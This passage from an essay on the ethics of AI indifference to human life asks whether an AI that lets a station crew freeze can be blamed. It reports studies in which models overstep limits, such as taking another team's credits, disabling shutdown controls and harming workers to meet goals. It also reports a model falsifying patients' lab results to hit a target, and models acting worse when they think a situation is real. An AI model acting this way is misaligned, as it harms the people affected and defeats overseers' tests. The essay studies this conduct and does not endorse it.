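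That is a good reason to doubt that today's models are indifferent by default, but not a conclusive one. A system, like a con artist, can predict what people value without giving it any weight. Later training that rewards success at tasks could also weaken any concern the model absorbed from human writing.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) looked for the behavior that the thesis predicts by giving ten models seven routine computing jobs. Each job had an official procedure and a useful shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was available and the shortcut was forbidden, and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not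 succeed. In one such case, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

The low overall rate counts against the strong claim that capable agents do such things by default. The rate rose when the honest route failed, as one would expect of agents that sometimes put the goal before the rules. Raising the stakes to "critical" had no effect, but when the shortcut was permitted, the models took it less often if it was useless. No lives were at risk in any of the jobs, so the results don't show how much weight the models would give to a death.

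### Is indifference as bad as malice?

Henry Sidgwick thought the difference between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it mattered much less than people suppose. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he proposed that in precise moral or legal discussion, "intention" should cover every consequence a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that people can't escape responsibility for a harm they foresaw by saying they didn't desire it. By his definition, the AI in version 2 intended the deaths, since a 0.62 chance makes them probable.

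Anscombe attacked this view in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). In her example, a man supports a child, and it would be wrong for him to stop because he no longer wants to pay. But suppose he has to choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, where he can't support the child. Anscombe complained that, on Sidgwick's view, he is equally responsible for the loss of support whether he withdraws it on purpose or goes to prison, so he can only weigh how bad the results would be.

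Sidgwick seems right that people have to answer for the harms they foresee. His definition of intent is less attractive, because it hides the difference between foreseeing a death and intending it. That difference affects what an agent will do next, such as whether it has a reason to put out the crew's stove. We can blame someone for a death they foresaw without saying they intended it.

P. F. Strawson's view that blame responds to the quality of a person's will explains how indifference to life differs from intent to kill. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he imagined someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much whether the person does it by accident while trying to help him, in contemptuous disregard of his existence, or out of a wish to injure him. But he would resent the disregard and the ill will in a way he would not resent the accident.

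If a human engineer made the AI's choice in version 2, the crew's families would have reason to resent the engineer, even if they knew the engineer had nothing against the crew. In version 3, they would have reason only if the engineer should have checked the building. Whether a zero in a machine's score can express disregard, or is merely a fact about the machine, depends on whether the machine can be blamed at all.

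Malice may still seem worse, because a malicious agent counts the victim's death as a gain. It would kill the crew even if it already had the answer, and even at a loss to itself. An indifferent agent leaves people alone unless it has something to gain from harming them.

One reply uses these numbers. If a better theory of ice is not worth 1.2 deaths, the right weight is above 83.3. An indifferent AI then falls short by more than 83 points, and a mildly malicious one, with a weight of −1, falls short by one point more. A defender of the usual ranking can answer that a negative weight is a different kind of fault, because the malicious agent treats a reason against killing as a reason for it. That seems correct, and it justifies some extra resentment. But the two agents are still much closer to each other than either is to someone who gives the crew proper weight.

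In some ways indifference is also more dangerous. People who hate usually hate somebody in particular, but an agent that gives life no weight threatens anyone in its way. Such an agent is harder to detect because it shows no hostility and may behave impeccably as long as safety doesn't interfere with its goal. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a designer can also build one by accident, which is unlikely with a malicious machine.

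One advantage of indifference is that penalties work on it. If the operator deducted more than 83.3 points for each death, the AI in version 2 would wait. But this works only if the operator finds out about the deaths. If the AI could hide half of them, the deduction would have to exceed 166.7 points, and if it could hide all of them, no penalty would be enough. So malice is probably the worse attitude, but someone deciding whether to put a machine in charge of the heating has more reason to worry about indifference.

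### When indifference counts as murder

The law sometimes treats indifference to life as seriously as an intent to kill. Under the Model Penal Code, a killing is murder if the killer acts purposely, knowingly, or recklessly in circumstances that show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Other reckless killings are manslaughter.

An older Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), is close to version 2. A 17-year-old loaded one bullet into a five-chamber revolver, held it against a 13-year-old friend in a game of "Russian poker", and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed the boy. Malone had nothing against his friend and said he had not expected the gun to fire. The state's supreme court put the danger at 60% or more and upheld his conviction for second-degree murder. It found malice in an old legal sense, which includes reckless disregard for the consequences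 and does not require malice in the ordinary sense.

The engineer in version 2 also adds 60 percentage points to the risk of death by diverting the power for the sake of some measurements. A jury in a state that follows the Code could reasonably call that extreme indifference and convict the engineer of the same crime as one who needed the crew dead. An engineer who had agonized over the decision and tried to warn the crew would be harder to convict.

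Under English law, when a defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure anyone, jurors may find intent only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant knew it. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, whose skull fractured on a hard surface. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told jurors they could infer intent if Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords decided that this was not enough and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

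In England, the engineer in version 2 would probably be guilty of manslaughter rather than murder, however little he cared about the crew's lives, because a 0.62 chance of death is not a virtual certainty. A prosecutor might still argue for murder because freezing people is virtually certain to injure them seriously even if they survive. In version 1 the engineer aims to kill the crew, so killing them would be murder at any probability.

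Neither rule is obviously better. The American rule captures what is worst about version 2, but it requires jurors to decide what counts as "extreme" indifference, and they already have trouble distinguishing knowing from reckless conduct. The English rule is more precise, but under it a person who knowingly takes a 60% chance of killing two people does not count as a murderer.

### Measuring the weight that models give to people

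Researchers have begun to test how language models trade harm to people against success at a task. For *MANAGERBENCH*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,440 short management scenarios with the help of three AI models, and had 25 people rate a sample for harm and realism. In one scenario, an AI runs a wheat harvest as a storm approaches. It must choose between shrinking the safety zones around field workers, which speeds up the work but leads to sprains, cuts or bruises in 15% of cases, and keeping the zones, which leaves about 10% of the crop in the field and risks the AI being replaced by a competitor.

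People were at risk of harm in 1,428 of the scenarios. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, chose to spare them least often, in 7% of these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4 most often, in 96%. GPT-4o spared them in 44%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56%, and GPT-5 in about 88%.

In the other 1,012 scenarios, pursuing the goal would damage only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. Claude Sonnet 4 pursued its goal in just 13% of them, so its 96% in the first set may reflect a habit of avoiding anything described as harm more than any special concern for people. Qwen-3-8B pursued its goal in 98%, so it was almost as willing to harm workers as to damage furniture. There is clearer evidence that GPT-4o gave people some weight, though not much, since it was willing to damage objects in 97% of cases but harmed people much less often.

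The models recognized harm even when they chose it. Simhi and colleagues asked them to compare the harmfulness of the options on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant that the option serving the goal was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. People's ratings averaged 2.1. Qwen-3-8B gave the most severe rating of any model, 1.1, yet chose that option most often. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest, 3.0, and chose it least often. Evidently, these systems can recognize that something is harmful without giving the harm much weight, as in version 2 of the station.

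The weight was also easy to change. When Simhi and colleagues told the models to achieve their goal and that nothing else mattered, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from sparing people in 56% of scenarios to under 1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell only to 90%. The instruction closely resembles Special Order 937 in *Alien*, which made all other considerations secondary. A model that obeys it may have given some weight to people's lives before a user told it that only the goal mattered.

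In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) examined the trade-off between goals and harms in a single older model, Qwen2.5-32B. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. The goals ranged from finishing a weekly report to preventing 100 deaths. The harms ranged from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to canceling an emergency dispatch and knowingly leaving someone to die.

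They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. Then they measured how strongly the model leaned toward doing the harm in each conflict, and fitted a simple formula:

lean toward harm ≈ constant + *b* × importance of goal − *c* × severity of harm

This has the same form as the score at the polar station. For an indifferent model, *c* would be 0, because the severity of the harm would not affect its choices. The formula predicted 56% of the variation in conflicts that Jaipersaud and Creager had held back, compared with 23% using importance alone and 30% using severity alone. The model therefore gave harm some weight, but a sufficiently important goal could outweigh it. The severity scale also covers threats, leaks and impersonation, so *c* does not measure the weight given to life alone.

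### What a forced choice leaves out

A model that must answer A or B can't warn the crew, ask for permission or look for a third option, which a careful agent would try first. The answer format can also affect how often a model chooses harm. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of their conflicts into short fictional scenarios. The model's probability of choosing harm was 38% when it had to pick a label. It chose harm in 48% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 74% when it had to issue a command to a software tool.

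They also placed the same conflicts in a simulated office mailbox. The model did the harm in 45% of runs when the prompt spelled out the situation, but in only 3% when it had to find the relevant messages and work out the situation for itself. In 84% of the runs where it had to work out the situation, the model never reached the point of either doing the harm or refusing. The low rate therefore doesn't show restraint, because in most cases the model had not chosen to spare anyone, just as the AI in version 3 would not have if its instruments had broken down.

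A model's stated preferences may also not motivate it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, including numbers of lives saved, and found that each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would bring about a given outcome if they won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. The models could do better work, because when they were urged to try harder, judges preferred the result 77% of the time.

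This result is a reason to be cautious about using a questionnaire to infer how much a model values life. It doesn't show that models are indifferent, since writing a better essay is an unusual way to save a life and a model might show concern in other ways. The models did somewhat worse work when winning would fund something harmful than when no outcome was at stake.

The weight also varies with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same choices while they were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such setting. The rate at which a model traded money for a human life was typically 1.89 times as high in one context as in another. At the station, a change of that size could raise *w* from 60 to 113, so the AI would divert the power in one context and leave the heating on in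 the other. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing a change to an AI's own values or code outranked preventing one death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, and in none when it was a news article. To find out what weight a machine gave to life, an investigator would therefore need to test it in conditions very close to those in which the person died.

### Evidence on the models of 2026

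Newer models have mostly been tested with less than a life at stake. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, later updated with 2026 models) gave agents 40 office and laboratory tasks with a performance target that was hard to meet honestly. The rate of serious violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the twelve models were at 25% or above.

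In one task that resembles the cases of dangerous research on people, an agent had to recruit at least 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. The agent, MiniMax M2.7, had no evidence that the other 25 patients' laboratory results were wrong, but it decided they were probably data-entry errors and overwrote them with values that met the requirements. Nothing suggests that it aimed to hurt the patients. It changed their results because their ineligibility kept it from reaching the target.

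Li and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own runs afterwards. The models that had committed violations rated 61% to 96% of those violations as unethical. As in the management scenarios, the models could usually recognize that an action was wrong, but this did not reliably stop them from taking it.

The most recent results are more encouraging. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the leading models passed at least 93% of tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. Claude Opus approved switching off a faulty software test three times, against its instructions, but it always refused to switch off a check that protected people with a sesame allergy. We would expect this if the model gave real weight to possible harm to a person.

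The same models could still endanger a patient. In a simulated resuscitation, a surgeon asked for an electric shock while a guide wire was in the patient's vein. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 refused, but in 89% of their runs they then ordered the wire out so that they could give the shock. The protocol prohibited this too. This looks like bad judgment about a rule rather than indifference, since the point of a resuscitation is to save the patient. A death caused this way would fit neither version 1 nor version 2.

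To tell such errors from indifference, investigators need to know whether the model recognized the danger. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, suggest comparing similar runs. In one run of a simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors and never mentioned fraud. In another run, it identified the problem and refused. The comparison shows that the model was able to recognize the harm, but not that it did so in the run where it helped.

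Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In an earlier set of simulations, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* found that a model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. If that holds for other models, an investigator who reruns a fatal decision in a simulation could find more concern for life than the machine showed when people died.

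## Whether the machine itself can be blamed

An investigator who shows that an AI gave no weight to the crew's lives has found a fault in it, but boilers have faults too, and people don't blame them. To blame the AI, rather than just repair it or switch it off, the investigator would also have to show that it is the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

Dennett took up this question in his 1997 essay on HAL. In *2001*, HAL kills the astronaut Frank Poole and three hibernating crew members, then locks Dave out of the ship. Dennett thought that HAL's lack of feelings would not be a defense to a murder charge, because guilt in law requires purposes and beliefs. Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could have a guilty mind in the legal sense. Many computer programs already have simple states that work like purposes and beliefs.

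Dennett credited Deep Blue, not its programmers, with beating Kasparov, because Deep Blue found the winning moves. But that doesn't make Deep Blue morally responsible, since it can't consider cheating and so nothing it does on a chessboard could be a misdeed. Dennett argued that a moral agent also needs beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, so that it can notice what it wants, criticize it and change it. HAL seems to have them, since it remarks that it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. The AI at the polar station doesn't have them, because it ranks outcomes by their score and can't evaluate whether the score is a good one.

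Even if HAL is a moral agent, it may have an excuse, such as insanity. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL has to conceal the truth about the mission, and the conflict slowly wears it down. If HAL has something like emotions, the strain could have unbalanced them. Dennett thought this would justify a verdict of diminished responsibility, as it does for people.

Another possible excuse is brainwashing, since HAL's makers trained it for the mission. Training usually makes people more responsible, but Dennett thought it becomes brainwashing when they can no longer think for themselves and new evidence and arguments don't change their minds. The only sign of this he found in HAL was a mistake, which is weak evidence because any intelligent machine can make one.

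Dennett seemed most sympathetic to a defense of duress. The astronauts were planning to disconnect HAL, and HAL may not have known that they could wake it again. It may also have believed that the mission would fail without it. This might excuse HAL for attacking Frank and Dave, but it is a poor excuse for killing three people who were asleep.

Nothing threatens the station's AI, and it is working as its designers built it, so neither duress nor insanity applies. Brainwashing is a closer match, because no argument about the crew could change what the AI does. But a brainwashed person has lost the ability to respond to such arguments, and this AI never had it. The AI is therefore more like the young child at the switch, who doesn't need an excuse, than like a person who is excused.

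### Control and knowledge

People don't usually deserve blame for what they couldn't control. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input. That alone can't clear them, because the same may be true of people if every human decision has earlier causes. Many philosophers instead ask whether an agent would have acted differently if it had a good reason to. The station's AI controls the heating in this sense, since it would have left the heating on if that had improved its chance of getting the answer. But it can't use that control for moral reasons, so it would not have left the heating on for the crew's sake.

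Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) set a higher standard in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. In their view, a fully autonomous agent sets its own goals, chooses among meaningful options, and can revise its values after reflecting on them. They argued that AI systems could do none of this, and compared them to people who grew up under severe oppression and hold values that others imposed on them.

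Formosa and colleagues described AI systems as rigid and purely reactive. That description is out of date, because the agents of 2026 carry out long tasks and find routes that their developers never intended, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The argument Formosa and colleagues made about values is harder to answer, because an agent can be very inventive about how to reach a goal and still be unable to reconsider the goal.

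To be blamed, an agent must also know what it is doing. The AI in versions 1 and 2 does, since its model includes the 0.62 chance that the crew will die. The AI in version 3 does not, and its ignorance would be a good defense unless it came from caring too little to check. To blame a language model for a death, an investigator would need evidence that it recognized the danger at the time, not just that it could have.

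### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

A machine could know that the crew will probably die without grasping that this is a reason to leave the heating on. Véliz argues that only a being with feelings can grasp such a reason. She imagines "moral zombies", which behave just like people but experience nothing. They give to charity and protect the vulnerable, or betray and injure people, without feeling pleasure, pain or guilt. She thinks algorithms are partial moral zombies.

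Véliz argues that a moral agent governs itself and answers to others for what it does. Both require it to respond to moral reasons as reasons, not merely follow instructions. To do that, it must understand what it means to hurt someone, and nobody can understand this without having felt pain. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie may move, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain.

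Véliz writes that a machine's values could at most be items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their importance. The weight on life is such a number, and on this view it can't substitute for concern. An AI with a weight of 90 would keep the crew warm, but in Véliz's view it would not value them any more than an AI with a weight of 0 does.

Véliz also doubts that anyone could program moral judgment. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a rough substitute for telling it not to make them suffer, but then the robot wouldn't vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but sooner or later the robot would meet a case nobody had thought of. This is a good objection to machines that follow written rules, but it is weaker against language models, which learn from a vast number of examples and don't need a special rule about vaccines.

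Some of Véliz's other evidence is also out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest. Language models now refuse some tasks and change their responses when a user gives them a reason. Véliz could reply that these refusals are merely products of training, but then behavior can't settle the question, and her case depends entirely on the claim that moral understanding requires feeling.

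Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, rejects that claim. She imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent but is not conscious, meaning there is nothing it is like to be the robot. She asks whether it could have each of four capacities that moral agency requires.

To be blamed, the robot would have to be able to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these need not feel like anything. A traveler who believes that Switzerland is a country may have no particular feeling about it, but acts on the belief by packing a passport. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any sensation of wanting.

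The robot would also need moral concepts, such as pain and wrongness. It wouldn't know what pain feels like, but it could share the concept of pain that people apply to others. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler compares this to a blind person's concept of red, which is incomplete but still a concept of red.

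Responding to moral reasons is more demanding. An agent has to notice the facts that matter morally, treat them as counting for or against an action, and change its decision accordingly. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, the agent must notice the bystander, count the injury against that route, and take a longer one. Véliz thinks that an agent must also "feel the pull" of such reasons. Semler points out that people sometimes do the right thing when they feel nothing, or when their feelings pull them the other way.

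Finally, the robot would have to understand why some acts are wrong. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding as a set of abilities, which include following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in your own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar new case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. People can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they can't imagine what it is like to be one.

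Véliz replies that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, but someone who has felt some pain can use it to understand the rest, whereas the robot has nothing to start from. Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but she asks what the felt experience adds. A zombie that had injured someone might be able to explain why that was wrong and offer to pay for the injuries. Semler doesn't see why it should escape responsibility just because it doesn't know how the injury felt.

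Semler's case is stronger on this point. An agent does not need to have felt cold to know that freezing people to death is a serious reason not to divert the power. Véliz's argument is more persuasive about what happens afterwards. A being without feelings could admit a wrong and make amends, but it could not feel remorse, which is part of what victims want from those they blame. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler herself argues that people should sometimes prefer a conscious decision-maker to a moral agent that isn't conscious, because the latter feels no emotions and nobody can wrong it. She thinks this matters in relationships and for some forms of responsibility.

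The station's AI would not meet Semler's conditions either. It has beliefs and goals, but no moral concepts, and no fact about the crew's welfare could change its decision. Current language models come much closer, since they can explain fluently why an act is wrong, though whether the explanation affects what they do is less clear. Some models that broke rules to meet a performance target later rated most of those violations as unethical. This doesn't prove that the models lack moral understanding, since people also do things they believe are wrong. But it makes a good answer to an ethics question weak evidence that a model responds to moral reasons. Semler does not claim that any existing AI is a moral agent.

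### Two kinds of blame

Part of this disagreement may come from treating blame as a single thing. In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished between attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to an agent if it reveals something about the agent's character, such as cruelty, so that it makes sense to judge the agent by it. An agent is accountable if others can also fairly make demands of it, and resent or penalize it when it doesn't meet them. A man who became cruel because of a terrible childhood really is cruel, even if it would be unfair to punish him for it.

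Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can deserve blame in the attributability sense. They compare two taxi drivers, the first of whom, Travis, is a human who cares only about profit. Driving down a long, narrow lane at night, Travis sees a man lying in the road. There is no room to drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers aren't paying attention and nobody else is watching, so he runs the man over. The second driver, Tesber, is a self-driving taxi with the goal of maximizing profit. In the same lane, it detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber is literally ruthless, just as Travis plainly is.

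Their argument uses a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, an agent is blameworthy for an action if it acts because it wants something bad for its own sake, or because it fails to want something good for its own sake. The second case is a lack of good will. Altehenger and colleagues therefore have to show that Tesber can want things, that it doesn't want to avoid killing people, and that the man died because it lacks this desire.

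Whether Tesber wants anything depends on what a desire is. If a desire is a tendency to do whatever one believes will bring something about, then Tesber desires profit. The same is true if a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behavior, because functions can come from design or learning as well as from evolution. Arpaly and Schroeder connect desire with learning from reward. When a man's dance partner smiles at a correct step, his brain strengthens the connection that produced the step, and his desire for smiles consists in his learning system working this way. Many AI systems learn by a similar process. The theory least favorable to Tesber is that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure. Even then, whether Tesber has desires depends on whether machines can feel, which is an open question.

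Since Tesber's only goal is profit, it clearly has no desire to avoid killing. It is harder to show that this absence explains the death, because countless absent things could have prevented it. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but the fact that aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth can't, even though that would also have saved them. Following Arpaly and Schroeder, Altehenger and colleagues hold that an absence explains an event only if the missing thing could easily have been there and would have made a difference. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing, and it would then have stopped for the man.

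The same test applies to the polar station. If the designers had given the AI a weight of 90 on life, it would have left the heating on in versions 1 and 2. The lack of that weight explains the deaths, so the AI is blameworthy in this sense. In version 3, a weight of 90 or even 9,000 would have changed nothing, because the AI's model contains no people for the weight to apply to. Lack of concern therefore doesn't explain the deaths in version 3, and the AI isn't to blame for them.

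The account also treats versions 1 and 2 alike. In both, the AI lacks good will but does not show ill will, because it doesn't want anyone's death as an end in itself. Altehenger and colleagues' example of ill will is a combat drone whose only desire is to kill.

An obvious objection is that toddlers and dogs also lack a desire to avoid killing people, and few of us would blame them. Altehenger and colleagues answer that biology prevents toddlers and dogs from having such a sophisticated desire, so its absence doesn't explain what they do. This reply has two problems. If a psychopath's brain makes concern for others impossible, his lack of concern wouldn't explain his crimes either. Yet Altehenger and colleagues cite philosophers who hold psychopaths blameworthy in this sense. The reply also implies that Tesber is a better target for blame because its designers could easily have improved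 it, which sounds more like a reason to blame the designers.

In another objection, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that robots can't be responsible because engineers give them their characters, much as a manipulator might implant values in a person. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so. That is a good answer about attributability, but it doesn't show that punishing Travis would be fair, and they don't claim that it does.

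"Ruthless" can be an accurate description of a machine, and it is more informative than "defective", since Tesber does just what it has learned to do. But this kind of blame consists only of negative judgment and disapproval, without resentment or any claim that the machine deserves to suffer. People who think blame has to include resentment could accept most of the argument but not call the result blame.

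### The comparison with psychopaths

Psychopaths are a useful comparison because some of them reason well but have little or no empathy or remorse. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) examines what this comparison, popular in newspapers, can establish about AI. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with many convictions, who wrote of emotions "that I know only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination", a description that could almost fit a language model. The important difference is that Abbott was conscious and could suffer, whereas there isn't enough evidence that any AI is or can.

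In a 1995 study, researchers asked psychopaths why it was wrong to hit a child. Some answered that it was not socially acceptable, as if it were bad manners. Neil Levy argued in 2007 that such people are not fully responsible, because they can't appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons and this isn't their fault. Véliz adopts this argument and extends it to machines.

Matthew Talbert disagreed in 2008. He argued that someone who knows his action will injure another person, and doesn't count this against it, treats the injury as though it didn't matter. In Nerantzi's summary, Talbert sees this as a commitment to rejecting moral reasons, and thinks it is enough for blame. The victim can object to being treated that way even if the psychopath could never have come to see things differently. Levy replied in 2014 that a psychopath's actions may not express this attitude. He argued that to intend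 the special kind of harm that only a person can suffer, one has to understand what a person is and why that matters, and that psychopaths don't fully understand this.

Talbert's argument probably doesn't apply to the station's AI, because a psychopath can consider a reason and dismiss it, whereas the AI only multiplies a probability by 100. In version 2 the AI has an estimate of the danger and gives it no weight, which looks like treating the crew's deaths as if they didn't matter. But the person who wrote the score is more likely to have decided that the crew's lives counted for nothing, if anyone did. On Talbert's view, a language model would be a much better candidate for blame if it described the crew's objection accurately and then froze them anyway, though Levy would still want to know whether it understood what it was describing.

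Nerantzi argues that people should judge the responsibility of psychopaths and machines consistently, though she doesn't try to settle whether either is responsible. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes. Someone who agrees with the courts can't excuse an AI just because it has no moral emotions, but could still appeal to other differences, such as its inability to suffer. If a lack of moral emotions does excuse an AI, that is a reason to excuse psychopaths too.

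### Companies, fines and punishment

People often blame companies, even though companies have no feelings. Christian List compares AIs to companies in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021). Like a company, an AI can represent how things are, have goals, and act on both. To be responsible for a decision, it would also have to be a moral agent, with enough knowledge and control. List sees no reason in principle why an AI couldn't meet these conditions, even if existing systems don't. He also suggests, as Altehenger and Menges report in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024), that an AI could be backed by assets or insurance, so that it or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation.

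The comparison with companies weakens when someone has to answer for the harm. Companies consist of people, who can understand a criticism, feel ashamed and change how the company works. As Semler notes, those who think moral agency requires consciousness can say that a company borrows it from its members. An AI has no members to borrow it from. A fine also affects a company because its owners and managers want to keep the money. If the station's AI paid a fine from a fund that didn't affect its score, the crew's families would get compensation, but the AI would have no reason to act differently.

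In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. People can switch it off, reprogram it or destroy it, but in his view this is punishment only if the machine can suffer. Véliz agrees, and thinks locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging" because only a being that values freedom can lose anything by being locked up.

The station's operator could deter the AI by deducting enough points for each death, but this may not be punishment, because it isn't clear that a low score harms the AI. Altehenger and Menges suggest that to harm something, one must cause it pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or lower its quality of life. They think some machines have desires, but doubt that blaming a machine would normally frustrate those desires.

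Even if Sparrow is right that punishing a machine is impossible, the machine could still be blameworthy in the attributability sense. Nobody can punish a dead slaveholder, but he was still cruel. Sparrow's argument is much stronger against holding a machine accountable, because an agent that can't lose anything can't be penalized for what it did.

None of these philosophers discussed the polar station, so the verdicts below are inferences from their views. The verdicts concern the simple AI in the original case, whose score depends only on the answer.

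| View | Version 1: needs the deaths | Version 2: knows the risk | Version 3: doesn't know of the crew | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | It can't examine its own goals |
| Véliz | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | It has no feelings |
| Semler | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | It can't respond to moral reasons |
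| Altehenger and colleagues | To blame (attributability only) | To blame (attributability only) | Not to blame | Whether concern for life would have changed its decision |
| Talbert | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not to blame | Whether giving lives no weight counts as a judgment |
| Levy | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | It doesn't understand what a person is |
| List | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | It isn't a moral agent |
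| Sparrow | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | It can't suffer punishment |

None of the views distinguishes version 1 from version 2. Whether the deaths were a means or a side effect may affect how bad the decision was, but it doesn't help show that the AI is a moral agent.

A more capable AI would change some of the answers. Suppose a language model ran the station, could explain why the crew's deaths would be wrong, and sometimes gave up a goal for reasons like that. If it then diverted the power anyway, Semler and List would have grounds to blame it in versions 1 and 2, and Dennett might too if it could also examine its own goals. Véliz and Sparrow would still refuse to blame it unless it could feel. The case for holding any current system accountable is weak, since the system would need to respond reliably to moral reasons and have some way of bearing the consequences. Much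 less is required to call such a system ruthless or careless where the evidence supports it.

### What blaming a machine could achieve

Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming a machine can be worthwhile even if the machine doesn't deserve it. For example, blame might help correct the machine's behavior. An AI could learn from people's disapproval, or a supervisor could use their complaints to decide how to reprogram it. They suggest that machines might respond to blame better than people, who often get defensive or know what is right and fail to do it.

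That is probably too optimistic. Language models can also judge an action wrong and take it anyway, and a system that learns from blame may learn to avoid getting caught. Correction doesn't require blame either. An engineer can retrain the station's AI without disapproving of it, just as a mechanic can fix a car's brakes.

Condemnation is more plausibly useful, because it is partly for the benefit of other people. People condemn long-dead slaveholders to make clear what they won't accept and to help each other think about it, not to reform the slaveholders. The families of the station's crew might say that the AI treated two lives as worthless, to put on record that those lives mattered. Others could show solidarity by agreeing. Altehenger and Menges point out that this works whether or not the machine understands it.

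People can also respond by withdrawing their trust. They might revoke a ferry company's license after a fatal accident, and the station's operator could similarly stop letting the AI control the heating. This would be sensible even if the AI were no more blameworthy than a faulty thermostat. But unlike with a thermostat, the operator would have lost confidence in the AI's priorities, and so should also worry about everything else it controls.

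The greatest danger of blaming the machine is that it shields the people behind it from blame. Véliz warns that if algorithms become targets for blame, the people who design, commission and supervise them will have less reason to be careful. Altehenger and Menges agree that this worry is serious and can outweigh the reasons for blaming a machine. But they add that sometimes no person will be at fault, and that sometimes a victim needs support at once, when the real culprit isn't there to blame.

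Blaming the AI doesn't, in principle, reduce the blame anyone else deserves, and Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that Tesber's designers are innocent. But a company facing a lawsuit would probably be glad to hear that its AI was the culprit. The way people describe the fault can make it easier or harder for the company to avoid blame. The inquiry may stop early if they say only that the AI was to blame for the deaths at the station. Saying that it gave the crew's lives no weight naturally leads people to ask who set up its score and who put it in charge of the heating.

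## How people judge machines and humans for the same death

People bring their own habits of judgment to a real case, whatever philosophers conclude about blaming machines. An investigator who readily excuses a person's fatal accident but not a machine's could go wrong at every earlier step, from working out the machine's aim to deciding whether the risk was justified. Psychologists measure such habits by describing the same event to two groups, with a human actor for one and a machine for the other.

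### Accidents and intentions

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo and colleagues, 2021) is the largest collection of these comparisons. It reports more than 80 experiments in which 5,904 people in the United States rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong an action was. Each person judged only humans or only machines, so nobody could compare the two.

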